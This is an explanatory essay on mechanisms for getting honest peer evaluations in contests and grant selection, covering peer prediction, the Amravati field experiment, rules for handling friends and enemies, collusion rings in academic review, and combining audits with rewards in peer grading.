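Truth is a best report under the serum only if the others are truthful too. Suppose instead that all the competitors report "weak" about one another and forecast that nobody will say "strong". Every forecast is then exactly right, and everyone earns the maximum score of 2, compared with 1.54 when everyone is truthful. With B at 34, they each earn 68 instead of 52, and the designer learns nothing. Forecasts of 0 also leave no room for a shift, so a participant's report on a rival no longer affects their own payment, and lying is free.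 (Faltings lists the robust serum among the mechanisms that avoid uninformative equilibria, but this example shows that the basic version does not.)

Witkowski and Parkes suggest fixing the total budget. In a group of at least four, the designer secretly picks one person at random to set aside, runs the serum among the rest and gives that person whatever money is left. Since the group always receives the same total, its members cannot all gain by coordinating on a useless answer. Doing so is still an equilibrium, but it no longer pays better than telling the truth.

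Later mechanisms pay nothing for uninformative reports. Faltings credits Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) with the idea of comparing reports across several similar tasks. In a peer mechanism, each task would be a different candidate. The designer pays 1 if two reviewers agree about the same candidate, and subtracts 1 if their reports on two different candidates match. In the example with 80% accuracy, truthful reviewers agree about the same candidate 68% of the time, and their reports on different candidates match 50% of the time, so they earn 0.18 on average. If everyone always says "weak", both rates are 100% and everyone earns zero. If everyone reports the opposite of their signal, they still earn 0.18, but the designer might notice that the reports made no sense.

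The original version assumes that people use the same strategy for every task. Competitors may not do so, since they have the most reason to lie about their closest rivals. Faltings describes a 2023 variation by Zhang and Schoenebeck that removes this assumption by using the same report in both comparisons.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives a general reason why such payments work. The framework pays for mutual information, a measure of how much one person's report reveals about another's. Changing a signal before reporting it can lose information but cannot add any, so no lie raises the expected payment. However, Faltings notes that the proofs for many of these mechanisms require an unlimited number of reports. A village or grant panel may have only a handful for each candidate.

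### Opinions, and reporters with a stake

Peer prediction can reward honest reports of some opinions. Two guests may disagree about a hotel without either being wrong, but if one guest's enjoyment makes another's more likely, the designer can use one review to score the other. When tastes are unrelated, L is zero and no payment is large enough to make honesty worthwhile. Olckers and Walsh conclude that paying for truth is not particularly applicable to entirely subjective reports. Opinions that divide into camps cause a different problem. If researchers from two schools of thought predictably disagree about a proposal, one school's approval may predict the other's disapproval, and the serum would then shift the forecast the wrong way.

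Most of the theory also assumes that reporters don't care what the designer does with their answers, but competitors for a prize do care. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes study experts who forecast an event and have a stake in the decision that follows, such as a climate scientist with ties to a company that builds flood barriers. They prove that no finite budget can remove all manipulation if the decision depends on the experts' beliefs, even though the designer can eventually check the forecasts against what happens.

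The reason is that a small lie barely reduces the expert's expected payment. Suppose that an expert gains 5d by shifting a forecast by d, and that the designer uses the quadratic rule with B at 34. The lie reduces the expected payment by 34d², which is much less than 5d when d is small. The expert does best by shifting the forecast by 5/68, or about 0.07, for a net gain of about 0.18. Doubling B halves the lie but doesn't eliminate it, so a designer who bases a prize on finely graded scores has to accept some exaggeration. A yes-or-no report doesn't allow small lies, which is why a finite payment can satisfy BL ≥ ΔV.

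Wüthrich and colleagues find that, when a decision is based on the average forecast, the unavoidable manipulation shrinks as the budget or the number of experts grows, as long as the experts' total stake stays the same. In a peer mechanism, each additional reporter is usually another competitor with a stake, so adding reporters may not help.

### Entrepreneurs in Amravati

The main field test of peer prediction in a peer mechanism is *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022). The researchers put 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India, into 274 groups of about five neighbours. Group members ranked themselves and one another on measures such as profits, income and assets. They also predicted whose profits would grow most after a grant of 6,000 rupees (about $100). A lottery then gave grants to about a third of the owners.

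Hussam and colleagues randomly varied three conditions between groups. Half the groups learned that high rankings would improve a person's chance of a grant, while the others learned that the rankings were only for research. Some groups ranked in private, while others knew that their neighbours would see their answers. Some received a fixed fee, while others received payments based on the robust truth serum. The serum suited the setting because nobody can observe how much a person's profits would have grown both with and without a grant. It also let the researchers pay people without a long delay, which was useful because people might not trust outsiders to return.

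Grants raised monthly profits by an average of 9.4% of the grant's value, but by an estimated 24% to 30% for people whom neighbours had placed in the top third. For those in the bottom third, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Choosing recipients by the neighbours' predictions instead of by lottery would have roughly tripled the return on the grants.

The predictions also added to what the researchers could learn from a survey. When they picked a top third using only facts such as education and existing profits, the grant raised that group's monthly household income by 13.6% of the grant's value. Adding the neighbours' predictions increased this to 38%. For business profits, the increase was smaller, from about 29% to 35%. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the study's main findings and found one minor coding error. But everyone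 made these predictions before hearing that rankings might affect the grants, so the figures reflect what neighbours know rather than what they would report in a contest.

### What happened when grants were at stake

To measure honesty, Hussam and colleagues compared neighbours' rankings of profits, income and assets with each household's own survey answers. When nothing was at stake, a one-percentile rise in a household's average ranking was associated with a 0.24-percentile rise in the survey. When grants were at stake, this association was 30% weaker for average rankings and 34% weaker for individual rankings.

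The actual stake was small. For each question, the highest-ranked person received one lottery ticket on top of the 20 that everybody had. In a group of five with one grant, this raised the chance of winning from 20% to 20.8%, so ΔV was about 48 rupees. However, participants didn't know how many extra tickets there would be and may have expected more.

On some questions entrepreneurs could also place everyone in the top fifth of the community, while on others they had to rank their neighbours. The loss of accuracy was about the same in both cases, so having to rank people did not noticeably protect the reports from manipulation here.

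The table shows the accuracy of the rankings that neighbours gave one another, on the same scale as before.

| Condition | No grant at stake | Grant at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Private, fixed fee | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Public, fixed fee | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Private, paid for truth | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Public, paid for truth | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Paying for truth more than doubled accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.26, when a grant was at stake and reports were private. Averaged over public and private reports, it raised accuracy by about 0.09, offsetting almost all of the loss from having a grant at stake. Both estimates are imprecise because each condition had only about 34 groups. The increase for private reports is significant only at the 10% level, and the average increase falls just short of significance at that level.

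When people reported in private, paying them for truthful reports increased accuracy almost as much without a grant at stake as with one. This suggests that the payments did more than offset the temptation to lie for a grant. They may also have made people think harder, or reduced favouritism that existed even without a grant. Reporting in public improved accuracy only when no grant was at stake. Hussam and colleagues suggest that neighbours may press people to be honest while relatives press them to be generous, and that a grant strengthens both pressures.

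Favouritism was clearly part of the problem. Without payments or publicity, people ranked their relatives and close friends (as identified by the rest of the group) above other members. Both payments and publicity reduced this. Some people may also have lied to help poorer neighbours, since the rules favoured those with the highest profits, income and assets, but that would not explain why they favoured their own relatives.

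Payments had no detectable effect on what people reported about themselves. These reports were somewhat less accurate when a grant was at stake, though the difference could be due to chance. Payments large enough to stop people from promoting their relatives may be too small to stop them from promoting themselves.

### Trusting a formula nobody explains

Hussam and colleagues told the entrepreneurs that people who reported what they truly believed would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage, but did not explain the serum to them. An earlier field study, *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016), had found that truthful answers maximised respondents' expected earnings under the serum. The promise was therefore reasonable, but the experiment tested whether people responded to it, not whether they could work out the best report for themselves.

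This distinction matters because the formulas are hard to understand. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 mechanisms and concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity and suggests testing simpler ones. In one experiment he describes, with 1,284 people, researchers told some participants that they would earn most by predicting the answers of a team of skilled forecasters. These participants made significantly more accurate forecasts than people who received no reward for accuracy. The rule is easy to explain, but it requires a team of outsiders whose judgement participants trust.

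Hiding the formula may even help at first. Hussam and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people can report more accurately when they don't know the details of a payment rule. But the entrepreneurs took part only once. In a contest that repeats every year, participants would see what they and their neighbours had earned, and some might discover that they earn more by agreeing on an answer than by telling the truth.

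## Friends, enemies and collusion

Most of the results so far assume that participants act alone and care only about their own prize. But real competitors have relatives, friends and rivals, and they can talk to one another and agree on an answer.

Suppose a, b and c compete under uniform random dictatorship, where one randomly drawn ballot decides the winner. Both a and b think c is the best candidate, and c prefers a.

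| What they do | a's chance | b's chance | c's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is truthful | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| a nominates b as a favour | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a and b nominate each other | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the second row, a's own chance is unchanged, as impartiality requires, but a has helped a friend at c's expense. In the third row, a and b have traded votes, and each has gained 1/3 compared with telling the truth, which neither could have done alone.

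Impartiality even makes it easier for allies to keep a promise to support each other. In an ordinary vote, supporting an ally can put the ally ahead of you, which gives you a reason to break the promise. Under an impartial rule, you gain nothing by breaking it, so a little loyalty is enough to make you keep it. Similarly, a little honesty is enough to keep other people truthful.

### Letting only neutral people judge

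In *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński study a designer who wants to give a grant to somebody needy. Everyone except the designer knows who is needy. Any two people are friends, enemies or neutral, and the feeling is always mutual. People care first about their own chance of winning. If two outcomes give them the same chance, they prefer the one that is better for their friends and worse for their enemies, whether or not those people are needy.

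A strategyproof rule then has to do more than an impartial one. It must also prevent people from shifting the other chances towards their friends or away from their enemies. If the designer knows all the relationships, one solution is to use only neutral opinions. For each person i, the designer takes three steps:

1. Collect the reports of everyone who is neutral towards i, and rule i out if any of them says that i isn't needy.
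2. Use the same people's reports to count how many participants are needy, ignoring what they say about themselves, their friends and their enemies. A participant counts as needy unless one of the remaining reports says otherwise.
3. If the count is z and i is still in the running, give i a 1/z chance of the grant.

Suppose a and b are friends, c and d are neutral towards everyone, and only a and c are needy. If everyone is truthful, a and c each win the grant with probability 1/2. If b tries to help a by saying that c isn't needy, c's chance falls to zero, but a's stays at 1/2 because the designer calculates it from the reports of c and d alone. The designer keeps the grant the other half of the time.

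Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński prove that this rule is always strategyproof. They also prove that it always chooses somebody needy, if anyone is, as long as every two people have a neutral judge in common. This condition holds if each person is neutral towards more than half the group. Without a shared judge, the count in the second step can be wrong. In their three-person example, only the first person is needy, the first two are neutral towards each other, and the third has no neutral judges. Nobody can rule the third person out, so the first and third each win with probability 1/3, and there is no winner with probability 1/3.

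The rule also depends heavily on people knowing who is needy, because one negative report excludes somebody. If a needy person has ten neutral judges and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, all ten will call that person needy only about 35% of the time. As with impartial rules in general, the judges have no reason to be careful.

Judges don't always have to be neutral. Someone who dislikes two candidates equally has no reason to favour either. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński use this to design a rule in which enemies do the judging. The designer names a default winner in advance, and any probability of winning that the others don't receive goes to that person. The judges are the default winner's enemies, and each judges only their own enemies, so ruling out one enemy only helps another. If every two of the other participants share an enemy among the judges, the rule always finds a needy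 person when there is one. A similar rule works with friends.

A community split into two hostile camps is harder to deal with because nobody in it is neutral. Suppose that friends of friends are friends, enemies of enemies are friends, and friends of enemies are enemies. With four or more people, a strategyproof rule can then always find a needy person only if everyone is friends or there are at least three groups with no ties between them. With three such groups, any two people have a neutral judge in a group that neither belongs to.

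### When the designer doesn't know who is friends with whom

Partitions based on known conflicts of interest have the same problem as the neutral-judge rule, because the designer must know who is close to whom. Asking people doesn't solve the problem, because someone who wants to help a friend can claim to be neutral. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński prove that if the designer doesn't know the relationships and there are four or more people, no strategyproof rule can always choose somebody needy.

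The proof for four people compares two situations. In the first, only a is needy, and a and b are enemies. In the second, only d is needy, and c and d are enemies. All other pairs are neutral. In both situations, every pair of people has a judge who is neutral toward both, so a designer who knew the relationships could always choose correctly.

Suppose everyone reports truthfully in the first situation, so that a wins for certain. If a switches to the report that would be truthful in the second situation, a still wins, because a's report cannot change a's own chance. Suppose b then switches in the same way. If that lowered a's chance, b would have had a reason to lie in the first situation, because a is b's enemy. So a must still win.

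In the second situation, d wins when everyone reports truthfully. If d and then c switch to their reports from the first situation, d must still win, by the same argument. But the designer now has the same four reports as before: a's and b's from the second situation, and c's and d's from the first. Both a and d would have to win the same grant.

The designer must therefore accept a rule that sometimes chooses the wrong person. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński compare two such rules. In their version of random dictatorship, the designer draws one person, who gives the grant to a needy friend if possible and otherwise to another friend. A person without friends chooses someone they are neutral towards, and a person with only enemies chooses one of them. In the other rule, the designer draws two candidates and everyone else votes between them. Voters support a friend over a neutral person and a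 neutral person over an enemy, so need affects their vote only when they feel the same about both candidates.

Suppose each person is needy with probability 0.3. A grant given to somebody at random then goes to a needy person 30% of the time. Under random dictatorship, the result depends on how many friends the dictator has, since a person with f friends has at least one needy friend with probability 1 − 0.7ᶠ.

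| Dictator's friends | Chance that the winner is needy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |

A vote between two random candidates finds a needy person at most 51% of the time, because sometimes neither candidate is needy. Random dictatorship is therefore at least as good when everybody has two or more friends, but it is no better than a random draw when everybody has exactly one. The two-candidate vote is safer in that case. It always beats a random draw if the community has no more than two of the three kinds of relationship, or if friends of friends are friends and the other two patterns above hold. In a community of 20 people where all three patterns hold, it finds a needy person at least 37% of the time.

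### Why groups are so hard to resist

These rules take friendships into account, but they do not prevent people from making deals. Alon and colleagues consider rules that no group can manipulate to the benefit of all its members. They prove that, with n people and k prizes, such a rule can guarantee at most k/(n − 1) of the best possible support. Choosing the winners at random, which ignores every report, guarantees k/n. With 100 people and ten prizes, a rule that resists group manipulation can guarantee at most 10.1%, compared with 10% for the lottery.

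The proof needs only a group of two. When nobody nominates anybody, at least two people, a and b, each win with probability at most k/(n − 1), because otherwise the chances would add up to more than k. Suppose a and b then nominate each other. This cannot raise both their chances, or they could gain by doing it even when neither thought the other worthy. So at least one of them, say a, still has a chance of at most k/(n − 1). If a then withdraws the nomination of b, a becomes the only person with a nomination, and a's chance stays the same.

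As with the earlier impossibility results, the worst case has only one nomination, so the theorem doesn't show how much damage a few colluders would do in a large contest. But the theorem counts a group as successful only if every member's chance rises, which leaves out cases in which one person pays another for a vote.

Dividing competitors into groups partly protects against collusion. Olckers and Walsh note that people in the same group cannot collude, because their reports affect only outsiders. People in different groups can still trade favourable reports, and both can benefit if each group has prizes to win. Two allies placed at random land in different groups about half the time with two groups and about three-quarters of the time with four. A designer who knows about the alliance can put them in the same group, but colluders have a strong incentive to hide it.

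### Making neighbours pay for their favours

Another approach is to make people worse off if they do someone a favour. Olckers and Walsh illustrate the problem with a rule that gives aid to anyone who claims to be poor and whose neighbour agrees. Suppose A is rich, B is poor and the aid is worth 100. If A pays B 20 to confirm A's claim, A ends up with 80 and B, who also receives aid, ends up with 120. Both neighbours gain from the lie even though the rule is impartial.

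Rai removes this gain by giving each community a fixed budget. If two neighbours share a budget of 100 and both claim to be poor, each receives 50. If they agree that only b is poor, b receives all 100. If b falsely vouches for a, b loses 50 and a gains 50, so a cannot offer b enough to make the lie worthwhile for both.

The total must not depend on what the neighbours report. If the agency took back the money whenever both admitted to being rich, two rich neighbours would do better to agree to say that one was poor and split the 100. The agency must also keep to the budget when both neighbours are poor. It may be tempted to give them more than 50 each, but if people expect this, a poor person can again back a rich neighbour's claim to be poor without losing money. Rai finds that neighbours' reports are no help if the government cannot commit to a fixed budget.

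The disadvantage is that a poor person receives 50 if their neighbour is poor and 100 if their neighbour is rich. (Olckers and Walsh describe it the other way round, but the rule implies this.) The method also works only because the two neighbours bear the whole loss from their lie. In a grant call with 100 applicants, two people who trade favourable reviews take places mainly from the other 98.

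### Exchanged favours in academic review

In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman warned in Communications of the ACM that groups of researchers were secretly arranging to support one another's papers at computer science conferences. He believed that most reviewers were honest, but the temptation to collude is strong because conferences of the kind he described accept only 15% to 25% of submissions, and some countries link promotions and salaries to the number of papers accepted. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* (2021) reports that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such collusion, and that Littman had heard similar allegations about reviews for US science funders.

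These accounts show that collusion happens, but not how common it is. Organisers can start looking for it in the preferences that reviewers state about which papers to review. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests whether these preferences, together with lists of authors, are enough to identify colluders. The researchers inserted simulated groups of colluders into two datasets, one containing real preferences from an AI conference and the other imitating those at NeurIPS.

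When ten colluders all asked to review one another's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true group by only 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A list of ten suspects, five of them innocent, would score 33%. Groups that escaped detection reviewed up to 30% of their members' papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

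The main difficulty is that honest specialists also want to read one another's work, so many innocent groups look much like guilty ones. Jecmen and colleagues suggest that other evidence, such as how closely each paper matches a reviewer's expertise, might help, but they did not test it. They also warn that a false accusation can ruin a career, and say organisers should investigate thoroughly by hand before acting against anyone.

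Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, look instead at the effect of the reviews. They remove the reviews by a suspected group and check how many of its members' papers would no longer be accepted. They compare this with the effect of removing the reviews by randomly chosen groups of the same size. Two further tests check whether the group's reviews lowered outsiders' scores and whether reviewers disagreed more than usual about its members' papers.

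In simulations based on ICLR 2021, the method distinguished collusion from ordinary disagreement well, but it requires most reviewers to be honest. It limits false alarms only relative to random groups, so researchers who honestly prefer one another's methods could be mistaken for colluders.

Since detection is unreliable, organisers also try to make favours harder to arrange. In 2021, AAAI, another AI conference, did not let two authors review each other's papers. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) extends this rule to longer circles, such as a reviewing b, b reviewing c and c reviewing a. Finding the best assignment without circles can be computationally hard, but the paper shows that an assignment without short circles always exists in some realistic settings, and that a quick approximate method works well in practice.

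Organisers can also assign reviewers partly at random. If no reviewer has more than a 50% chance of receiving any particular paper, a reviewer who promises a favour won't be assigned the paper at least half the time. According to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), this lowers the quality of the match between reviewers and papers by 5% to 15%.

### Can a group defeat audits and payments?

Colluders can easily defeat audits that check only disagreements by making sure that they agree with one another. The statistical test by Stelmakh and colleagues would also miss a traded favour, since it checks whether reviewers' rankings help their own work, not an ally's.

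Random checks against a ground truth resist collusion better, because liars cannot change what a check finds by agreeing with one another. A larger group is also more likely to have a member caught. If the designer catches each false report with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of five colluders who each submit one is 41%. This deters the whole group if one discovery leads to the others. But if the only penalty is losing the prize, a helper with no chance of winning can still lie without risk.

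Payments reduced favouritism among the entrepreneurs in India, but peer prediction makes truth the best report only when others are truthful. Two colluding reviewers can be enough to undermine it. Suppose, in the earlier truth serum example with 80% accurate signals, that two allies agree to call a strong rival weak. If the designer scores one ally's report against an honest reviewer's, the lie loses 0.15 per unit of payment on average. If the designer scores it against the other ally's report, the lie gains 0.72, provided that the forecast the designer shifts is honest.

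The lie therefore increases the expected payment if the designer uses the ally for comparison more than about 17% of the time. In a group of five, only three people besides the reviewer can report on a given rival, so a single ally would be used for comparison a third of the time. The reviewer would then earn more on average by lying, and raising the payment would only increase that gain. With 20 possible comparison reviewers, a single ally would be used 5% of the time, and the lie would again lose money on average.

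## What each approach costs and how they combine

An impartial rule costs accuracy, an audit costs checking time, and a reward costs money or places in the ranking.

| | Impartial rule | Audit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Usually who reported on whom | A ground truth, or for the ranking test, random assignment of reviewers | Several reports on each candidate that tend to agree when honest |
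| Money needed | None | The cost of the checks | Payments to everyone, unless the reward is part of the prize |
| What it guarantees | No report changes its author's own chances, whatever others do | Lying does not pay if the expected penalty is large enough | Truth is a best report if the others are truthful and the payment is large enough |
| Cost in accuracy | About one good proposal in 30 in simulations, more when few people can judge | None from the counting of reports | A bonus for consensus can suppress unusual but correct opinions |
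| Effect of honest mistakes | Nobody suffers for them, but they affect who wins | Some honest people look guilty | Truthful and false reports earn more similar amounts |
| Typical failure | Careless reports and favours to friends | Liars with nothing to lose | Everyone agrees on a useless answer |

A designer can also tolerate some manipulation. Olckers and Walsh note that researchers who found favouritism in aid programmes still thought local selection could be the best option. In Malawi, village chiefs were more likely to give food subsidies to their relatives, but an outside committee may cost more and choose recipients less well.

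### One condition for audits and payments

Adding together the earlier conditions for audits and payments gives a single one. Someone who cares only about the prize, the penalty and the reward has no reason to lie if

ΔV ≤ qF + BL

The left side is a liar's expected gain, and the right side is the liar's expected loss. The condition is a simplification, not a result from the literature. It assumes that the audit and the payment work independently and that people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses.

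Suppose again that a lie gains 5. If an audit catches 5% of lies and the penalty is 50, the expected penalty for lying is 2.5. The payment for truthful reports has to offset only the remaining 2.5, so it can be half as large. In the truth serum example with 80% accurate signals, B falls from 34 to 17, and an honest participant's average payment falls from 52 to 26 per candidate.

In this combination, the audit is far cheaper than the rewards. If a check costs 20 and always exposes a lie, checking one report in twenty costs an average of 1 per report and saves 26. The designer pays the reward to every honest participant, whereas a penalty costs the designer nothing and falls only on people the audit catches. Rewards are therefore most useful when something limits the audit, such as a shortage of inspectors or a low ceiling on penalties.

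Mistaken penalties mean the payment has to be larger. If the audit also penalises 2% of honest people, it covers only (0.05 − 0.02) × 50 = 1.5, and the payment has to cover 3.5.

In practice the two may not be independent. If the designer also takes back the whole reward from anyone caught lying, a liar in the example risks losing another 24 or so, which adds about 1.2 to the expected loss. But one measure can weaken another. In the Amravati experiment, when a grant was at stake, people who were paid for truthful reports seemed less accurate if their neighbours could see the reports, though the estimates are imprecise.

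An impartial rule changes the other side of the condition by setting Δ to zero. Any payment or audit that makes lying even slightly costly then makes truth strictly best for someone who cares only about the prize and the money. For example, checking one report in a hundred, with a penalty of 10 for lying, makes a lie worse than the truth by 0.10 on average. This would solve the indifference problem of impartial rules.

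Even with an impartial rule, the payment or audit has to outweigh the reviewer's remaining motives. If reading the proposals carefully takes effort worth 2 to a reviewer, careful honesty has to earn at least 2 more than a careless report. Without the impartial rule, if a careless lie also gained the reviewer 5, careful honesty would have to earn at least 7 more than the lie to make up for both the effort and the lost gain.

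### Do payments help when some checks are possible?

If a few checks are so effective, peer prediction may add little. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) conclude in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that it can even make things worse.

One example is students grading one another's essays. A student who reads an essay carefully learns something about its quality, but this takes effort. Glancing at it takes no effort and shows its length, layout and spelling. These features may be poor evidence of quality, but every student sees the same ones, so students can use them to coordinate their grades.

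If graders all judge by a simple feature such as length, they can undermine the payments described earlier, which reward agreement about the same essay but subtract matches between different ones. Suppose everyone calls an essay "strong" if it is longer than the median. Two graders then always agree about the same essay, and their reports on different essays match half the time, so they earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 on average. Careful graders who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, earn only 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

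Gao and colleagues prove that the problem is general. A mechanism designed without knowledge of how the signals behave cannot distinguish reports of quality from reports of length. If it rewards one kind of signal at least as well as another, then in some situation the first kind is the superficial one. Since careful reading also takes effort, every student would then be better off if the whole class reported the superficial signal.

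In a large class, students might not agree on which feature to use. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) acknowledge this in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, but argue that students who combine several superficial features could still arrive at similar estimates.

The instructor can break the agreement by grading some essays and rewarding students who match the instructor's grade. For reports that the instructor doesn't check, students can receive either a flat reward or a peer-prediction reward. Gao and colleagues show that the flat reward never requires more checks than the peer-prediction reward, and usually requires fewer.

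To see why, suppose that a careful student earns 0.30 on average when checked, while a student who reports length earns nothing because length is unrelated to quality. Careful reading takes effort worth 0.03, and the instructor checks each report with probability p.

1. With flat pay, a student earns the same from unchecked reports whatever they say. Careful grading is worthwhile if 0.30p is at least 0.03, so the instructor has to check 10% of reports. This is true whatever the other students do.
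2. With peer prediction, suppose that everyone starts by reporting length. The instructor must either give a single student a reason to break away or make honesty more rewarding for the whole class.
3. A student who breaks away gains 0.30 from each check but loses 0.50 on each unchecked report, because the others are still reporting length. Breaking away is worthwhile only if 0.30p is at least 0.50(1 − p) + 0.03, which requires checks on 66% of reports.
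4. If the whole class switches to honesty together, each student loses only 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32 on each unchecked report. Honesty is more rewarding if 0.30p is at least 0.32(1 − p) + 0.03, which requires checks on 56% of reports.

Under peer prediction, the checks have to make up for both the effort of reading and the loss of an easy reward. Shrinking the peer payments brings the required share of checks down towards 10%, but never below it.

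The proof requires that, if effort were free and there were no checks, reporting the superficial signal would be an equilibrium and would pay everyone at least as much as honest reporting. Gao and colleagues find that this condition holds for every peer-prediction mechanism they know of that works without knowledge of the signals, including the robust truth serum.

### How much this result rules out

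The result depends on a demanding standard, which requires the designer to eliminate the superficial equilibrium or make it less rewarding than the truth. A designer who only wants truth to be an equilibrium needs no checks in this example. If the others are honest, a careful student earns 0.18 and spends 0.03 on effort, while a student who reports length earns nothing. Flat pay still requires the instructor to check 10% of reports.

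So the disagreement is about whether real participants would settle on the superficial answer. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed. People reported truthfully under peer prediction in several studies, but coordinated on uninformative answers in another, from 2014. Students who grade one another every week have much more opportunity to coordinate than the entrepreneurs in Amravati, who had little because they took part only once.

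Gao and colleagues also assume the rewards are free to the designer, which is reasonable for course marks or online badges but not for cash. Their graders don't compete, so a contest would need enough checks to offset both the effort of grading and the gain from marking down a rival.

An instructor who notices that grades closely follow length could check more of those grades. In the analysis above, the chance of a check doesn't depend on the reports. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown drop this restriction in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, so suspicious patterns can lead to more checks.

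Another way to combine checks and rewards is to arrange the students in layers. In a 2015 scheme by de Alfaro and co-authors, which Gao and colleagues describe, staff check only the top layer, and students in each lower layer are rewarded for agreeing with the layer above. If the checks are enough to keep the top layer honest, each lower layer does best by being honest too, and no useless equilibrium remains. However, all the students have to know which layer they are in, and only some of them ever face a check.

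### Hiding checked work among the rest

In a survey at an Indian technical institute, 49% of 549 students expected their classmates to grade harshly in order to improve their own class rank. Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2024), in *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading*, report this survey and propose a mechanism for such competitive graders. It combines an audit with a reward:

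1. The instructor grades a few papers in advance.
2. Each student grades several papers, half of which are among those the instructor has already graded. The student cannot tell which ones.
3. The instructor compares the two sets of grades to estimate how harsh or generous each student is, and how consistent.
4. The instructor corrects each student's other grades for harshness or generosity, then averages the grades for each paper, giving more weight to consistent graders.
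5. Students can ask the instructor to regrade their own papers.
6. Each student earns extra marks according to how much their grades improved the accuracy of the final scores.

Suppose a student takes ten points off every paper. The instructor detects this from the papers graded in advance and adds ten points back to the others. Harshness that applies equally to every paper therefore has no effect on rivals' scores, on average.

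Students who grade inconsistently receive a smaller reward. They can also help their rivals, because students appeal only against scores that are too low. Suppose careless grading is equally likely to raise or lower a rival's score by six points. The rival keeps the extra points if the score is too high and recovers the lost points on appeal if it is too low, for an average gain of three. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that more consistent grading always benefits the grader, provided that students care about their own total at least as much as about everyone else's combined. Their basic result doesn't account for the effort of grading consistently.

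The mechanism takes little of the instructor's time. If each student grades four papers, the instructor in principle needs to grade only three in advance for a class of any size, because many students can grade the same ones. But students spend half their grading time on papers the instructor has already graded, and they may recognise papers that are used too often.

The correction also introduces errors. If an honest student's grades are typically off by five points, the average error across two grades is typically about 3.5 points, which the instructor mistakes for harshness or generosity. Correcting for it raises the typical error in the student's other grades from five points to about six.

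Lies about particular rivals are harder to correct. Suppose a student grades four papers, two of which the instructor has already graded, and takes 20 points off only the best one. Half the time, the instructor has not graded the best paper, so the lie goes undetected and that rival loses all 20 points from this grader. Otherwise, the student's grades look ten points too harsh on average across the two papers the instructor graded, and the correction adds ten points to each of the other two. On average, the lie gives rivals as many points as it takes from them, but it may still help a student who cares mainly about beating the best rival. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest measuring harshness separately for strong and weak papers, but they have not tested this.

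### The experiment with 69 students

Chakraborty and colleagues tried the mechanism with 42 students on a programming course. In a separate session, 27 other students graded the same quiz under the rule used by large online courses, where a paper's score is the median of its grades and graders earn no reward. In both sessions, students' pay depended on their rank, from 650 rupees for the top quarter to 50 for the bottom quarter. The instructor graded every paper to find the true scores.

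The table shows results for questions on which students could request a regrade, as percentages of the marks available.

| | Median rule | Hidden papers and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average marking down by graders, round 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Average marking down by graders, round 2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Average marking down by graders, round 3 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Shortfall in the final scores, round 3 | 14.8 | −1.2 |

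The new mechanism produced much more accurate scores but did not make the students more honest. In the last round, they marked one another down by almost the same amount under both rules. Chakraborty and colleagues had expected more marking down in that round, when students could retaliate for earlier grades without facing retaliation themselves.

This does not contradict the theory. The mechanism corrects for uniform harshness before it calculates the reward, so a uniformly harsh grader neither gains nor loses. As under an impartial rule, the students had no incentive either to lie in this way or to avoid it.

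Another test supports this explanation. Chakraborty and colleagues took the grades from the median session, where students had no reward for accuracy, treated two of each student's five papers as if the instructor had graded them in advance, and corrected the rest. The average error fell to zero. Correcting the grades was therefore enough to explain the improvement, at least in a supervised computer lab where students had little chance to be careless. The reward might matter more when students grade at home.

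The sample was small, with one session for each rule. In the last round, four of 27 scores were wrong under the median rule, compared with one of 42 under the new mechanism. The quiz had clear right and wrong answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about essays, where an honest grader might judge one argument harshly and another generously.

### Using an audit to choose the rule

An audit can also help organisers decide whether they need an impartial rule. Suppose that, with honest reports, an ordinary vote would choose 21 of the 30 best proposals and an impartial rule would choose 20. The impartial rule is worth adopting only if manipulation would reduce the ordinary vote's total by more than one.

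To find out, the organisers could run the ordinary vote for a year and also have outsiders rank all the proposals. If the vote chose only 17 of the outsiders' top 30, the shortfall could be due to manipulation or honest disagreement. The detection test by Stelmakh and colleagues can help separate the two.

A test for manipulation may detect some that does little harm, as may have happened at the Chinese firm, or miss manipulation altogether, as it usually did in the last round of the ranking game. The organisers also cannot judge the impartial rule fairly by applying it to the same year's reports, because some of those may be lies that people would not have told under that rule.

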